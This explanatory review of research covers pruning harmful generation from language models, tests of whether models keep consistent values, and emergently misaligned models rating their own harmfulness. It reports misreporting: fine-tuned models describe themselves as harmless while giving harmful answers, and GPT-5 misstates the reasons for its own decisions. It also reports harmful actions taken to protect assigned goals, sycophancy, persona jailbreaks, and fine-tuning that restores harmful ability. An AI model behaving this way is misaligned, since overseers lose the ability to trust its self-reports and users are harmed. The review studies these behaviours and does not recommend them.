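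These experiments therefore show clearly only that removing weights can reduce a model's ability to generate harmful text without removing its ability to detect it. None of them removed detection while leaving harmful generation intact. Qwen's harmfulness score fell from 0.17 to 0.07 after the removal, but the original score was too low for the drop to mean much.

### Whether safety training separates the weights

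If safety training creates the separation, the separation should be weaker in models without that training. Orgad and colleagues tested this by removing more and more weights and recording how far harmfulness fell before trivia accuracy dropped by more than five percentage points. The middle column of the table shows results with prefilling alone. For the last column, the researchers also removed refusal, so that a model could not get a low harmfulness score just by declining. This second test makes sense only for models trained as assistants.

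| Model | Reduction in harmfulness | With refusal removed |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B after basic pretraining | 37.1% | – |
| after a second stage of pretraining | 46.4% | – |
| after training on long texts | 70.4% | – |
| after fine-tuning on example answers | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| after training on preferred answers (DPO) | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| after reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 65.5% | 12.2% |
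| Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained only | 47.5% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 92.2% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, pretrained only | 93.5% | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96.3% | 95.2% |

The OLMo checkpoints are the most informative because they come from one model at different stages of training. After fine-tuning on example answers, pruning worked well only while the model could still refuse, so pruning seems to have strengthened refusal more than it damaged the ability to write harmful text. After DPO, pruning worked even with refusal removed. Mistral, which learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training, resembles OLMo before DPO.

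Orgad and colleagues conclude that training first adds refusal and later concentrates the ability to write harmful text in a small set of weights. They acknowledge that DPO itself may not be the cause, since several things change between checkpoints and only a controlled training experiment could separate their effects.

The pretrained Qwen is a problem for this account. It had no safety training as an assistant, but pruning reduced its harmfulness by 93.5 percent, more than in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Orgad and colleagues suggest that its pretraining data already contained refusals, and it did refuse or add a warning in 48 percent of cases before pruning. But OLMo did so almost as often after its second stage of pretraining, in 45 percent of cases, and pruning reduced its harmfulness by only 46.4 percent. Exposure to refusals may contribute to the separation, but how often a model refuses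 or warns does not predict it well.

The separation also seems to depend on model size. Among Qwen2.5 assistants, the 1.5-billion-parameter version showed none. The 7-billion version showed some, but pruning considerably reduced its general ability. The 14- and 32-billion versions were the easiest to prune cleanly. If this trend continued, harmful writing would be even easier to remove from much larger commercial models, but the result covers only one family of models.

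The tests in the table also used requests from the same collection as the requests used to select the weights. Pruning was less effective on the separate collection used for the other attacks. With refusal removed and the answer prefilled, the version of Llama that Orgad and colleagues used in their main experiments kept about half its harmfulness, as described above. The table gives the best result from any tested setting, so its figures are suitable for comparing models but overestimate how much ability pruning removes.

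### What the models still know

Thirty harmful examples were enough to restore part of the pruned models' ability to write harmful text. That is too few to teach a model how malware works or which arguments a scammer uses, so most of that knowledge must have survived the pruning. The explanations are also evidence of this, since a model needs to know something about fraud to explain why a request for help with it is dangerous.

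The harmful answers that pruned models gave after fine-tuning were often worse than their harmfulness scores suggest. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the original and pruned versions of Llama on the same examples and asked both to develop a tool for faking business reviews. The original described features such as invented reviewer profiles, while the pruned version wrote a name and one sentence saying what the tool was for. The automatic classifier scored the original's answer 0.95 and the pruned version's 0.81. The researchers therefore asked another language model to rate how useful each answer would be to a malicious user, from 1 to 10. After fine-tuning, the original models had a median rating of 9, while more of the pruned models' answers were rated between 1 and 4.

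This partial recovery has at least two explanations. Fine-tuning may rebuild the missing connection between the model's knowledge and its writing, but imperfectly because it uses only 30 examples. Or pruning may have removed some of what the model needs to write useful harmful text, such as the order of the steps. To test between these, one could fine-tune the pruned model on one harm and check whether detailed answers also return on an unrelated one. Fine-tuning on many more examples would not settle the question, because it could teach the model the missing content again.

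### Looking for the place where harmful writing happens

If pruning disables one step between reading a harmful request and writing the answer, removing weights in just a few neighbouring layers should have the same effect. Orgad and colleagues looked for those layers by pruning weights in half of each model's layers, then narrowing the range for as long as the effect lasted.

Pruning five of 32 layers in Llama, six of 48 in the smaller Qwen model and seven of 64 in the larger one disabled refusal as thoroughly as pruning every layer. Disabling harmful writing required pruning many more layers. In Llama, the smallest range that worked covered half the model, from layer 2 to layer 17, and in both Qwen models, pruning half the layers was not enough. The weights removed to disable harmful writing are few, but they are spread widely through the network.

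*Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, by Ganguli and Moraffah, reaches a different conclusion with causal mediation analysis, a method for estimating how much of a cause's effect passes through a given component. They studied versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters and of Llama-3.2 with 1 and 3 billion. The prompts came in pairs that differed in a few words, such as "Write a tutorial on how to make a bomb" and the same sentence with "book". While a model processed the harmful prompt, the researchers replaced the activations in one component with those from the harmless prompt. They then checked whether the prediction for the next token moved towards the harmless one:

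indirect effect = distance before replacement − distance after replacement

The distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all possible tokens. Suppose only two tokens are possible, "Sure" and "Sorry". The model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.8 and "Sure" 0.2 after the harmful prompt, and 0.1 and 0.9 after the harmless one. The distance is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. If replacing a layer changes the prediction for the harmful prompt to 0.5 and 0.5, the distance falls to 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and the indirect effect is 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6.

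The effect was near zero in the middle layers, positive in the late layers and negative in the last layer. In the late layers, it came mainly from the MLPs, which process each token separately, and much less from attention. These results are the basis for the paper's account, described earlier, in which the late layers produce a harm signal and a few neurons in the last layer act as a gate.

The example with "Sorry" and "Sure" shows a problem with this reading. When a model refuses the harmful prompt, a positive effect identifies components that help it *refuse*. The two prompts also differ in topic, so a component that only carries information about the topic (bombs or books) can also have an effect. In the detailed example with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the most likely next token was "calor" before the replacement and "shelter" after two of the replacements, and neither word looks like the start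 of a refusal or compliance.

The evidence for a gate in the last layer is also weak. Only the prediction remains to be computed after that layer, so replacing all the activations there should reproduce the harmless prediction exactly and give the largest possible effect. A negative value suggests a problem with how the replacement worked. Replacing small blocks of neurons produced no statistically significant peak, but this doesn't show that the gate involves only a small number of neurons, because the same result would occur if the effect were spread over many.

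The two studies conflict most directly over the late layers. Orgad and colleagues found that removing the generation weights from the second half of Llama-3.1-8B left harmfulness at 0.67, the same as without pruning. The studies used different models, and the mediation study measured only the next token, while the pruning study scored whole answers. Whole answers are the better measure of harmful writing, so the pruning results are the better guide to which layers' weights it depends on.

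### Separate weights acting on one representation

The weights chosen for the different abilities hardly overlap. Orgad and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of weights that two sets share by the number in either set:

J = shared weights / weights in at least one set

Two identical sets have an index of 1, and two sets with nothing in common have an index of 0. If each set has 50,000 weights and they share 3,000, the index is 3,000 / 97,000, or about 0.031. The index was below 0.033 for every pair of abilities.

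This overlap is small, but it may still be more than chance would produce. Two random sets of 50,000 weights in a model with 8 billion would share less than one weight on average, so 3,000 shared weights would be about 10,000 times as many as expected. The index also depends on the sizes of the sets. The method behind the larger refusal set removes roughly 2,600 times as many weights as the signed-score method. With that difference in size, the index would be only about 0.0004 even if the larger set contained every weight in the smaller one.

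A low index also leaves open whether the abilities use the same representation. With the weights written out, the toy model's scores for judging and writing are

verdict score = 1 × first number

writing score = 0.5 × first number + 1 × second number

In the toy model, the verdict uses one weight and the writing uses two others, so the Jaccard index of the two sets is 0. For the activation (3, 1), the verdict score is 3 and the writing score is 2.5. Setting the two writing weights to zero reduces the writing score to 0 and leaves the verdict score at 3. This is the same dissociation as in Llama, although both scores use the same number for harmfulness.

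Both abilities would use the weights in earlier layers that compute the first number, but the method might never select them. Recognizing that a text is about theft or poison also helps with news, novels and law, so the weights that do this may be on the list for ordinary tasks, and subtracting that list would keep them from being removed. Subtraction would not protect a weight used only for writing harmful text and detecting harm, because the ordinary examples contained no safety material. The experiment is therefore a fair test for shared weights specific to harm, and it found that detection mostly survives when the harm-specific weights that matter most for writing are removed. It provides much less evidence about shared weights that also serve other purposes.

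A small overlap also doesn't guarantee that two abilities are independent. Orgad and colleagues note that removing the weights for one ability sometimes affects another, even when the weights selected for the two barely overlap. Weights that rank just below the cut-off for an ability may still contribute to it, and one component may depend on what another computes. The removed weights are needed for most harmful writing in these models, but other parts of the model also help produce it.

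Pruning is better evidence of separation if it can also find shared weights, as it did in a newer study of a different behaviour. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) used pruning to study factual sycophancy, in which a model goes along with a user's false belief. Removing a tiny set of weights that supported this behaviour made open models less sycophantic and preserved most of their other abilities, but it also made them less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. The weights most important for sycophancy and for accepting corrections overlapped considerably.

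The models' answers had already suggested a link between sycophancy and responsiveness to good sources. In a comparison of commercial models, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78 percent of the time. When the suggestion came from a more credible source, the rates rose to 27 and 98 percent. Shapira and colleagues also found that prompts and steering meant to reduce sycophancy made models less responsive to good sources. The behavioural and pruning results both suggest that these two abilities share mechanisms, whereas in the case of harm, both kinds of evidence suggest that a model can keep much of its judgement when its outputs change. Orgad worked on both pruning studies, so the second does not independently replicate the first, but it does show that pruning can reveal shared weights where they exist.

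## Measuring whether values hold across tasks and roles

Besides weighing harm, a chat model can rank other values, such as honesty against loyalty or safety against convenience. Researchers can check whether it keeps the same ranking when it fills in a questionnaire, advises someone or acts. Value consistency means that the ranking stays the same across tasks, question formats or roles. This is a looser standard than generator-validator consistency, because two tasks can reasonably call for different answers.

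Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, define consistency by behaviour alone. They score a model's responses to several samples of prompts for some trait, such as the percentage that are truthful. The model has a consistent trait if the average squared distance of the scores from a single value is small. For example, scores of 88, 90 and 92 percent have an average squared distance from 90 of about 2.7, while for scores of 80, 90 and 100 percent it is about 67. The result holds only for the kind of prompt tested. Ward and colleagues found that truthfulness and harmfulness stayed steady over a conversation in some contexts, but in others mirrored the model's earlier behaviour.

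### What changes between two tests

A consistency test holds the values fixed and changes how the model encounters them:

| What changes | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Is honesty more important than loyalty?" | "Does loyalty matter less than honesty?" |
| Question format | Choose honesty or loyalty | Choose honesty, loyalty or "it depends" |
| Task | Say which value matters more | Decide whether to report a friend who cheated |
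| Role | Answer as an assistant | Answer as a soldier, or advise a user who prizes loyalty |

A model contradicts itself if it answers "yes" to one wording of a question and "no" to another, but if it prefers honesty and still helps a loyal user protect a friend, it may only be taking the user's values into account.

### Agreement rates and rank correlations

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of questions that get the same answer both times. It needs a correction for luck. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave people a long series of questions with four options each and repeated five of them with the options in a different order. People chose the same option 69.4 percent of the time, and guessing would achieve 25 percent. The corrected rate is

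(0.694 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.59

where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even people who answer the same question twice within two hours are far from perfectly consistent.

To compare whole rankings of values, researchers often use Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of values and d is the difference between a value's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1. Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, used a questionnaire on five moral concerns, once with the items in their usual order and once in random order. These are the average scores, relative to the overall average:

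| Concern | Usual order | Rank | Random order | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 0.60 | 1 | 0.14 | 2 | 1 |
| Purity | 0.28 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Loyalty to the group | −0.05 | 3 | −0.35 | 5 | 4 |
| Fairness | −0.29 | 4 | 0.04 | 3 | 1 |
| Authority | −0.54 | 5 | −0.08 | 4 | 1 |

The last column adds up to 8, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 8) / (5 × 24) = 0.6

This is weak evidence of agreement. Of the 120 ways to rank five values, 21 would give 0.6 or more, so a random ranking would do as well about one time in six.

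Lee and colleagues conclude that the order of the items does not explain the models' values. They report a Pearson correlation of 0.77, calculated from the scores instead of their ranks. The five averages above give 0.49, so the 0.77 presumably comes from a more detailed comparison.

### Questionnaires and everyday dilemmas

Huang and colleagues tested whether ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, make choices that match their self-reported values. Each model first rated how well 40 short portraits described it, which gave it a score for each of ten values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. The models then chose between actions in 3,000 situations taken from requests for advice on Reddit.

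In one of these, a separated parent objects to the child's father introducing their three-year-old to his new girlfriend. The options include proposing a meeting to clarify what the parents had agreed and using one's position as a parent to insist on being consulted. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 wrote the options, and each option was meant to express a different value. The share of choices for each value gave a second profile.

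The two profiles had an average Pearson correlation of 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the 47 people whose answers the researchers kept. The gap of 0.09 is too small to show that people are more consistent, because a single correlation across ten values has to reach about 0.63 to differ significantly from zero.

The models' choices were far more alike than people's. Every pair of models had a correlation of at least 0.99, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Huang and colleagues attribute this to alignment training, which they think has given the models nearly identical values. Part of the difference is probably noise, because each person answered only about 110 questions, while most models answered all 15,000 in five different wordings.

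The options may also explain the models' agreement. Proposing a meeting is better advice for the separated parent than asserting authority, and even someone who values power highly could see that. If the actions written for some values are usually worse advice, all competent advisers will avoid them. The choices would then partly measure which options are sensible, and a weak match with the questionnaire would be unsurprising. The correlation of 0.99 between the average of people's choices and the models' choices fits this explanation.

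### Letting a model abstain

Most such tests force the model to choose, even if it has no preference. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, measured the effect of this in 24 models. The models compared 16 values, such as privacy and creativity, in pairs, and then chose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas in which these values conflict. They had to pick a side in one format, but could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the other. The researchers left those two answers out when they ranked the values.

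When models had to choose in both tasks, the rank correlation varied widely from model to model. It was much higher when they could abstain from the abstract comparisons but still had to choose in the dilemmas. For Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, it rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When models could abstain in both tasks, it fell to around zero or below for many of them.

A model that is indifferent between privacy and creativity may pick whichever is listed first, and a test that forces a choice gives that pick the same weight as a firm preference. Allowing the model to abstain removes such picks from the stated ranking. But in the dilemmas, many models abstained so often that too few choices remained to rank 16 values reliably. The near-zero correlations are therefore poor evidence that the models act against their stated values.

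More capable models seemed more consistent, but only in the mixed format. Across the 16 models with a score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, the rank correlation between capability and consistency was 0.58 in that format, −0.2 when models always had to choose and −0.04 when they could always abstain. Whether more capable models appear to have more coherent values can therefore depend on whether they were allowed to answer "it depends". *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) reports that a 2025 study by Rozen and colleagues also found that the apparent consistency of models' values depends strongly on how researchers ask about them.

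### Stated reasons and inferred reasons

Freedman and Toni avoid general questions about values. They had GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B choose between two drugs, policies or software products and name the attribute that mattered most. Each option had four attributes, rated low, medium or high. From 400 such problems per theme, the researchers estimated how much weight each model gave to each attribute:

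log-odds of choosing A = constant + sum of (weight × difference between A and B)

Suppose drug A has high efficacy and low safety, drug B is medium on both, and they are otherwise equal. A is one level better on efficacy and one level worse on safety. With weights of 0.8 for efficacy and 1.2 for safety, and a constant of 0, the log-odds are

0.8 × 1 + 1.2 × (−1) = −0.4

The formula predicts that the model will choose B, mainly because of safety. If the model chooses B but gives efficacy as its reason, the stated reason doesn't match the inferred one.

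On new problems, the formula predicted 80.4 percent of choices, but the model's stated reason matched the one inferred from the formula only 61.0 percent of the time. The gap is partly due to the method. When the formula predicts the wrong choice, its inferred reason favours the option the model rejected, so a model that names an advantage of the option it chose cannot match it. Such a model can therefore match at most 80.4 percent of the time, and 61.0 is about three quarters of that. When the researchers replaced the drugs' durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named it in at most 0.3 percent of answers, which shows that they weren't naming attributes at random.

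Reasoning before answering improved the match for both GPT-5 models and Qwen in all three themes. The match for GPT-5-nano on policies rose from 55 to 75 percent. The match fell for Ministral, but the researchers had to compare two separately trained versions of that model.

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to decisions under uncertainty. In four medical tasks, a model could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate prompt, it estimated the probability that the patient was ill. The researchers then inferred which penalties for false alarms, missed illnesses and deferrals would best explain its decisions.

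Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed illness 4 and a deferral 0.5, and the probability of illness is 0.3. The expected costs are

diagnose illness: 0.7 × 1 = 0.7

rule out illness: 0.3 × 4 = 1.2

defer: 0.5

A model with these costs should defer. The table shows how often each model's decision was the cheapest one according to the costs it reported and according to the costs inferred from its decisions:

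| Model | Reported costs | Inferred costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |

The inferred costs have an advantage because the researchers chose them to fit these decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time, which a very low cost for deferring can explain without any careful trade-off. Still, 24.2 percent is worse than guessing among three options, so GPT-5 with minimal reasoning gave a seriously misleading account of its own decisions.

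If a model's preferences are stable, they should also predict what happens when someone corrects its probabilities. Yamin and colleagues put the true probability in the prompt and found a correlation of −0.26 between the improvement they had predicted and the actual improvement. The models had become more willing to decide, as though deferring now carried a larger penalty, so the prompt had changed their apparent preferences as well as their information.

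### Prices and exchange

If a model has coherent preferences, the values it gives two options separately should agree with how it compares them. Suppose it judges that a traveller would pay at most $400 for one flight and $500 for another, and the tickets cost $300 and $350. The traveller gains $100 from the first ticket and $150 from the second, so the second ticket's price could rise by $50 before the traveller stopped preferring it. If the model answers $90 when asked directly how much that price could rise, no single set of values for the two flights fits all three answers.

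In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) ran this test on six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They wrote descriptions of users looking for flights, apartments or hotel rooms, asked each question 15 times, and averaged the answers to cancel out most of the random variation. They then fitted a utility function, here a dollar value for each item, to the averages.

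No single utility function fitted all of any model's answers. The best fit was typically off by 1.6 to 6.1 percent of the price for flights and apartments, which might not matter to a traveller, but by 18.9 to 44.9 percent for hotels. In 48 comparisons per model, answers to direct questions about an exchange differed significantly from the separate prices 42 to 88 percent of the time, and implied the opposite choice 2 to 12.5 percent of the time.

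Qwen 3.6 27B had the largest error for hotels but failed the fewest statistical tests. Its answers probably varied more between attempts, which makes a real inconsistency harder to detect. Counting failed tests therefore favours models with more variable answers, so the size of the error is a better guide to consistency.

The models were estimating what a described user would pay, so these prices test the models as advisers and don't measure their own preferences. The study has no human participants. Earlier research that Ford and colleagues cite found that people seldom depart far from a consistent ordering after accounting for random variation, but that their stated prices depend on how a question is framed, so people might well fail the same test.

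*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes coherence about economic content from invariance to irrelevant features. A model could always prefer a cheaper ticket for the same flight and still change its choice between two different flights when their labels are swapped. The paper notes that when a language model answers with a single token, the way it chooses that token has exactly the form of a standard economic choice model. Answers to one prompt will therefore fit that form whether or not the language model has coherent values, so evidence of coherence has to come from comparing prompts.

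### From preferences to actions

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) examines whether a model works harder for an outcome it prefers. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.6 Plus, chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. Their choices were coherent enough that a fitted ranking predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices.

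Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt said that if its text won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. Other language models judged the texts without seeing the outcome. These are the shares of comparisons won, without ties:

| Comparison | Share won |
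|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| Told to make an effort against not told | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models could write better when told to, and the judges could detect the improvement, so an insensitive test alone does not explain the 51.2 percent. The result shows that preferring an outcome did not lead the models to do better work. They may still have preferences, just as a conscientious translator might do equally good work for two charities while preferring one.

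The results for harmful outcomes are more relevant to judging and generating harm. The models wrote worse texts when success would pay for something harmful, even after the researchers excluded refusals. Information about harm can therefore affect both the quality of a model's writing and whether it refuses, at least when the harm is in the stated consequence rather than the text itself.

Preferences and actions agreed much better in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026). The study gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct conflicts in which it could keep an assigned goal only by doing something harmful. The same conflict appeared as a choice between two tokens, as a story, or as a simulated mailbox that the model had to search. In one version, the model chose first and then acted by calling a software tool, and its choice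 predicted the tool call almost perfectly. This is an easier test than Zhou and Ackerman's, since the action directly carries out the choice.

They also split the rate of harmful actions into two parts:

harmful action rate = share of runs that settle the conflict × share of those that are harmful

Suppose a model acts harmfully in 10 of 100 runs, refuses in 10 and reaches no decision in the other 80. It chose harm in half of the runs where it reached a decision, but because those were only 20 percent of all runs, its harmful action rate is only 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 percent. In the simulated environments, low rates came mostly from unfinished runs, not refusals.

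Adding a fictional story made Qwen more likely to refuse but largely preserved the order of the conflicts from least to most likely to end in harm. The model would therefore appear consistent with and without the story if measured by rank correlation, but not if measured by harm rates.

### Assigned characters and advisers

Lee and colleagues tested whether playing a role changes a model's values. They had seven models from the Claude 3, GPT and Llama 3 families answer two questionnaires, playing 200 invented characters for each. The characters had details such as age, religion, occupation and country. On average, a model chose the same one of six options for about 60 percent of its answers to a question across the characters.

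Their inertia index measures this concentration:

inertia = 1 − entropy / log₂ 6

Entropy is 0 if every answer is the same and log₂ 6, about 2.58, if the answers are spread evenly over the six options. If half the characters choose one option and half another, the entropy is 1 and the inertia is 1 − 1/2.58, or about 0.61. Inertia was 0.50 for fairness and 0.46 for avoiding harm, but 0.17 to 0.20 for purity, authority and loyalty to the group.

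In the three models examined for this comparison, religion made the largest difference to tradition, as one would expect. The average tradition score rose from 2.48 for non-religious characters to 4.32 for Orthodox ones, while a character's sex had almost no effect on any value. Lee and colleagues consider stability desirable for avoiding harm but not for values that vary between human populations, because a model that keeps those values fixed represents people poorly.

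The stability on harm is limited evidence that values hold across roles, because none of the characters had a reason to approve of cruelty. A Polish farmer and a Kenyan clerk would probably both agree that hurting a defenceless animal is wrong. A villain would be a harder test. Persona jailbreaks and the toxic persona feature that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o suggest that a character defined by its morals can change a model's behaviour much more than one defined by its demographics.

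Huang and colleagues asked GPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek models either to pick the action that best expresses a value, such as achievement, or to answer as a person who strongly holds that value. When asked directly, the models picked the intended action 88.7 percent of the time, close to the 91.3 percent human experts scored on a small sample. Accuracy fell by up to 6.6 percent when the models played the person, which Huang and colleagues call role-play resistance. But the two tasks differ slightly, since a person who strongly values achievement doesn't always choose the action that best expresses it.

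Mahajan and colleagues put each model's stated ranking of the 16 values into its instructions before the dilemmas, in effect asking it to act on its own stated values. This often made the model's choices match the ranking less well, and did so for every Claude model tested.

### Absent values, poor tests or sensitivity to context

An inconsistent value profile could mean that a model has no stable values, that the test measured them badly, or that the model adapted sensibly to a different situation. Freedman and Toni take a position between the first two. They argue that models have "superficial beliefs", which are priorities regular enough to predict choices but which the models can only partly describe. On this view, a model's stated values can differ from those it acts on because it describes them poorly, even if its choices are quite regular.

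The evidence that the tests are at fault is strongest where a small change in format has a large effect. Allowing Llama-3.1-405B to abstain raised its correlation from a low positive value to a high one, with no change to its weights. In Huang and colleagues' study, rewording the instructions changed the questionnaire scores by 9.3 percent on average and the scenario choices by only 2.5 percent, so the questionnaire may be the weaker test.

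Whether an adjustment is sensible depends on whether the new version contains anything relevant to the decision. A doctor who defers without a test result and decides once she has it has not changed her values. Yamin and colleagues' models also became more decisive when the prompt repeated their own probability estimate, which added no information about the patient. That change is hard to defend as sensitivity to context, and so is a moral profile that shifts with the order of the questions. But people's values also matched their choices only weakly in Huang and colleagues' study, so if such a mismatch proved that models lack values, it would prove that people lack them too.

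All of these studies measure behaviour, and none tests whether stated and enacted values share a representation. Jaipersaud and Creager, like *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, use the scores a model assigns to possible next tokens, but these scores are still outputs. As with the gap between detecting harm and refusing, the stated and enacted rankings could match or differ whether or not they come from a shared representation.

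Steering could help separate these possibilities. Researchers could compute a direction for a value such as security from a model's activations while it fills in the questionnaire, then add that direction to its activations while it advises the separated parent. If the advice became more cautious, and adding a random direction of the same size didn't have this effect, at least some of the same representations would control the model's behavior in both tasks.

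## Testing whether models judge their own outputs accurately

Researchers have no independent record of a model's values, so they can only compare its self-description with its other answers. They can run a better test on models they have deliberately made harmful. For example, they can fine-tune a model on bad advice to cause emergent misalignment, count its harmful answers, ask it what kind of system it is, and check whether its description matches its behaviour.

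### Self-ratings before and after harmful training

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) ran this test on three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (the full model, mini and nano) in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They fine-tuned one copy of each on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions and another on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then tried to repair the copies by fine-tuning them again on correct answers or secure code.

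At each stage, the models answered 320 provocative prompts ten times each, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers for harmfulness. Only the most harmful answer to each prompt counted. The models also rated themselves on six scales, such as harmless to harmful, in four formats. In the first three, they chose between two words, gave a number, or rated statements about themselves. In the fourth, the researchers told them that harmless agents always answer in French and harmful agents in German, then checked which language they used.

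On a scale from 0 to 1, the average self-rating rose from 0.04 to 0.53 after the harmful fine-tuning and fell to 0.19 after the repair. Average harmfulness went from 0.07 to 0.55 to 0.34. The individual models were less consistent. The table shows each one's harmfulness and its self-rating on the harmless-to-harmful scale, in the original model, after harmful fine-tuning and after the repair:

| Model and training data | Harmfulness of answers | Self-rated harmfulness |
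|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, trivia | 0.07 → 0.80 → 0.18 | 0.00 → 0.64 → 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, trivia | 0.08 → 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.00 → 0.59 → 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, trivia | 0.07 → 0.73 → 0.60 | 0.06 → 0.63 → 0.17 |
| GPT-4.1, code | 0.07 → 0.41 → 0.17 | 0.00 → 0.59 → 0.08 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, code | 0.08 → 0.56 → 0.32 | 0.00 → 0.24 → 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, code | 0.07 → 0.21 → 0.23 | 0.06 → 0.27 → 0.31 |

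After the repair, the nano model trained on trivia still scored 0.60 for harmfulness but rated its own harmfulness at only 0.17. A developer relying on the self-rating would have concluded that the repair had mostly worked. In the mini model trained on code, the self-rating rose during the repair while harmfulness fell.

Across all 15 versions, the rank correlation between average harmfulness and average self-rating was 0.79. Without the three least and three most harmful versions, it falls to about 0.2. Narrowing the range lowers most correlations, but the drop suggests that self-ratings separate very harmful models from harmless ones much better than they rank the models in between.

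The trivia results also have a simpler explanation: a model trained to give wrong answers may call itself harmful because "harmless" used to be the right answer. On a questionnaire about six moral concerns, the full GPT-4.1 trained on wrong trivia reversed its position on all six, including authority and purity, while the one trained on insecure code reversed its position on only two. A model playing a villain might also reject all six, but a habit of giving the opposite answer would explain the pattern, and training on correct answers would remove that habit. The habit would not explain why the models trained on insecure code also rated themselves as more harmful. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned to describe themselves as misaligned without any introspection.

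### Harmful models that describe themselves as harmless

*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* tested a wider range of harmful training data on one open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The researchers fine-tuned six copies, each on a different dataset, and asked each copy 350 questions ten times. GPT-4o mini scored the answers from 1 to 5, and answers scoring 4 or 5 counted as harmful.

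Each copy then read 150 pairs of descriptions of AI systems and said which system in each pair it resembled more. One system might be cautious and challenge stereotypes, while the other considered gender equality unnecessary. The copies divided into two groups:

| Training data | Questions with at least one harmful answer in ten | Misaligned description chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports and bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
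| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The study calls the copies trained on financial, sports and medical advice *coherent personas* because their self-descriptions match their harmful behaviour. It calls the other three *inverted personas* because they give harmful answers but identify with the aligned system.

The first column makes the mismatch look larger than it may be. If each answer has only a 10 percent chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten is

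1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

The copy trained on insecure code may therefore have judged accurately that it usually resembled the harmless system. The same judgment is harder to defend for the copy trained on security advice, because that copy gave harmful answers to at least as many questions as the copies that chose the misaligned description.

A forced choice can also hide a partial change, because a model that leans only slightly towards the harmless description may choose it every time. On a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), the three inverted copies rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41, which understated their misalignment but was still higher than the original Qwen's rating of 0.04.

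The same division appeared in Llama-3.1-70B. Copies trained on financial (95 percent), sports (81 percent) and medical advice (76 percent) usually chose the misaligned description, while those trained on insecure code (1 percent), security advice (10 percent) and legal advice (14 percent) rarely did. But compared with the corresponding Qwen copies, the second group gave fewer harmful answers and rated themselves as more misaligned, so their self-descriptions matched their behaviour more closely.

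### Recognising and scoring their own answers

In another test, each Qwen copy was given one of its own answers and an alternative, and chose the one it would be more likely to give. The original Qwen had written the alternative, which was harmless when the copy's answer was harmful and vice versa. The copy trained on insecure code chose its own answer 97 percent of the time when that answer was low-harm, but 14 percent of the time when it was high-harm. The copies trained on financial, sports and medical advice chose their own high-harm answers 99, 93 and 88 percent of the time, respectively, but did no better than chance when their own answers were low-harm.

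None of these copies scored well on both kinds of answer, as a copy that recognised its own writing would. The insecure-code copy rejected 86 percent of its high-harm answers in favour of the harmless alternatives, so it chose the harmless text in most pairs, whether or not it had written it. The test seems to have measured which kind of text a copy associates with itself, rather than whether it can recognise its own writing.

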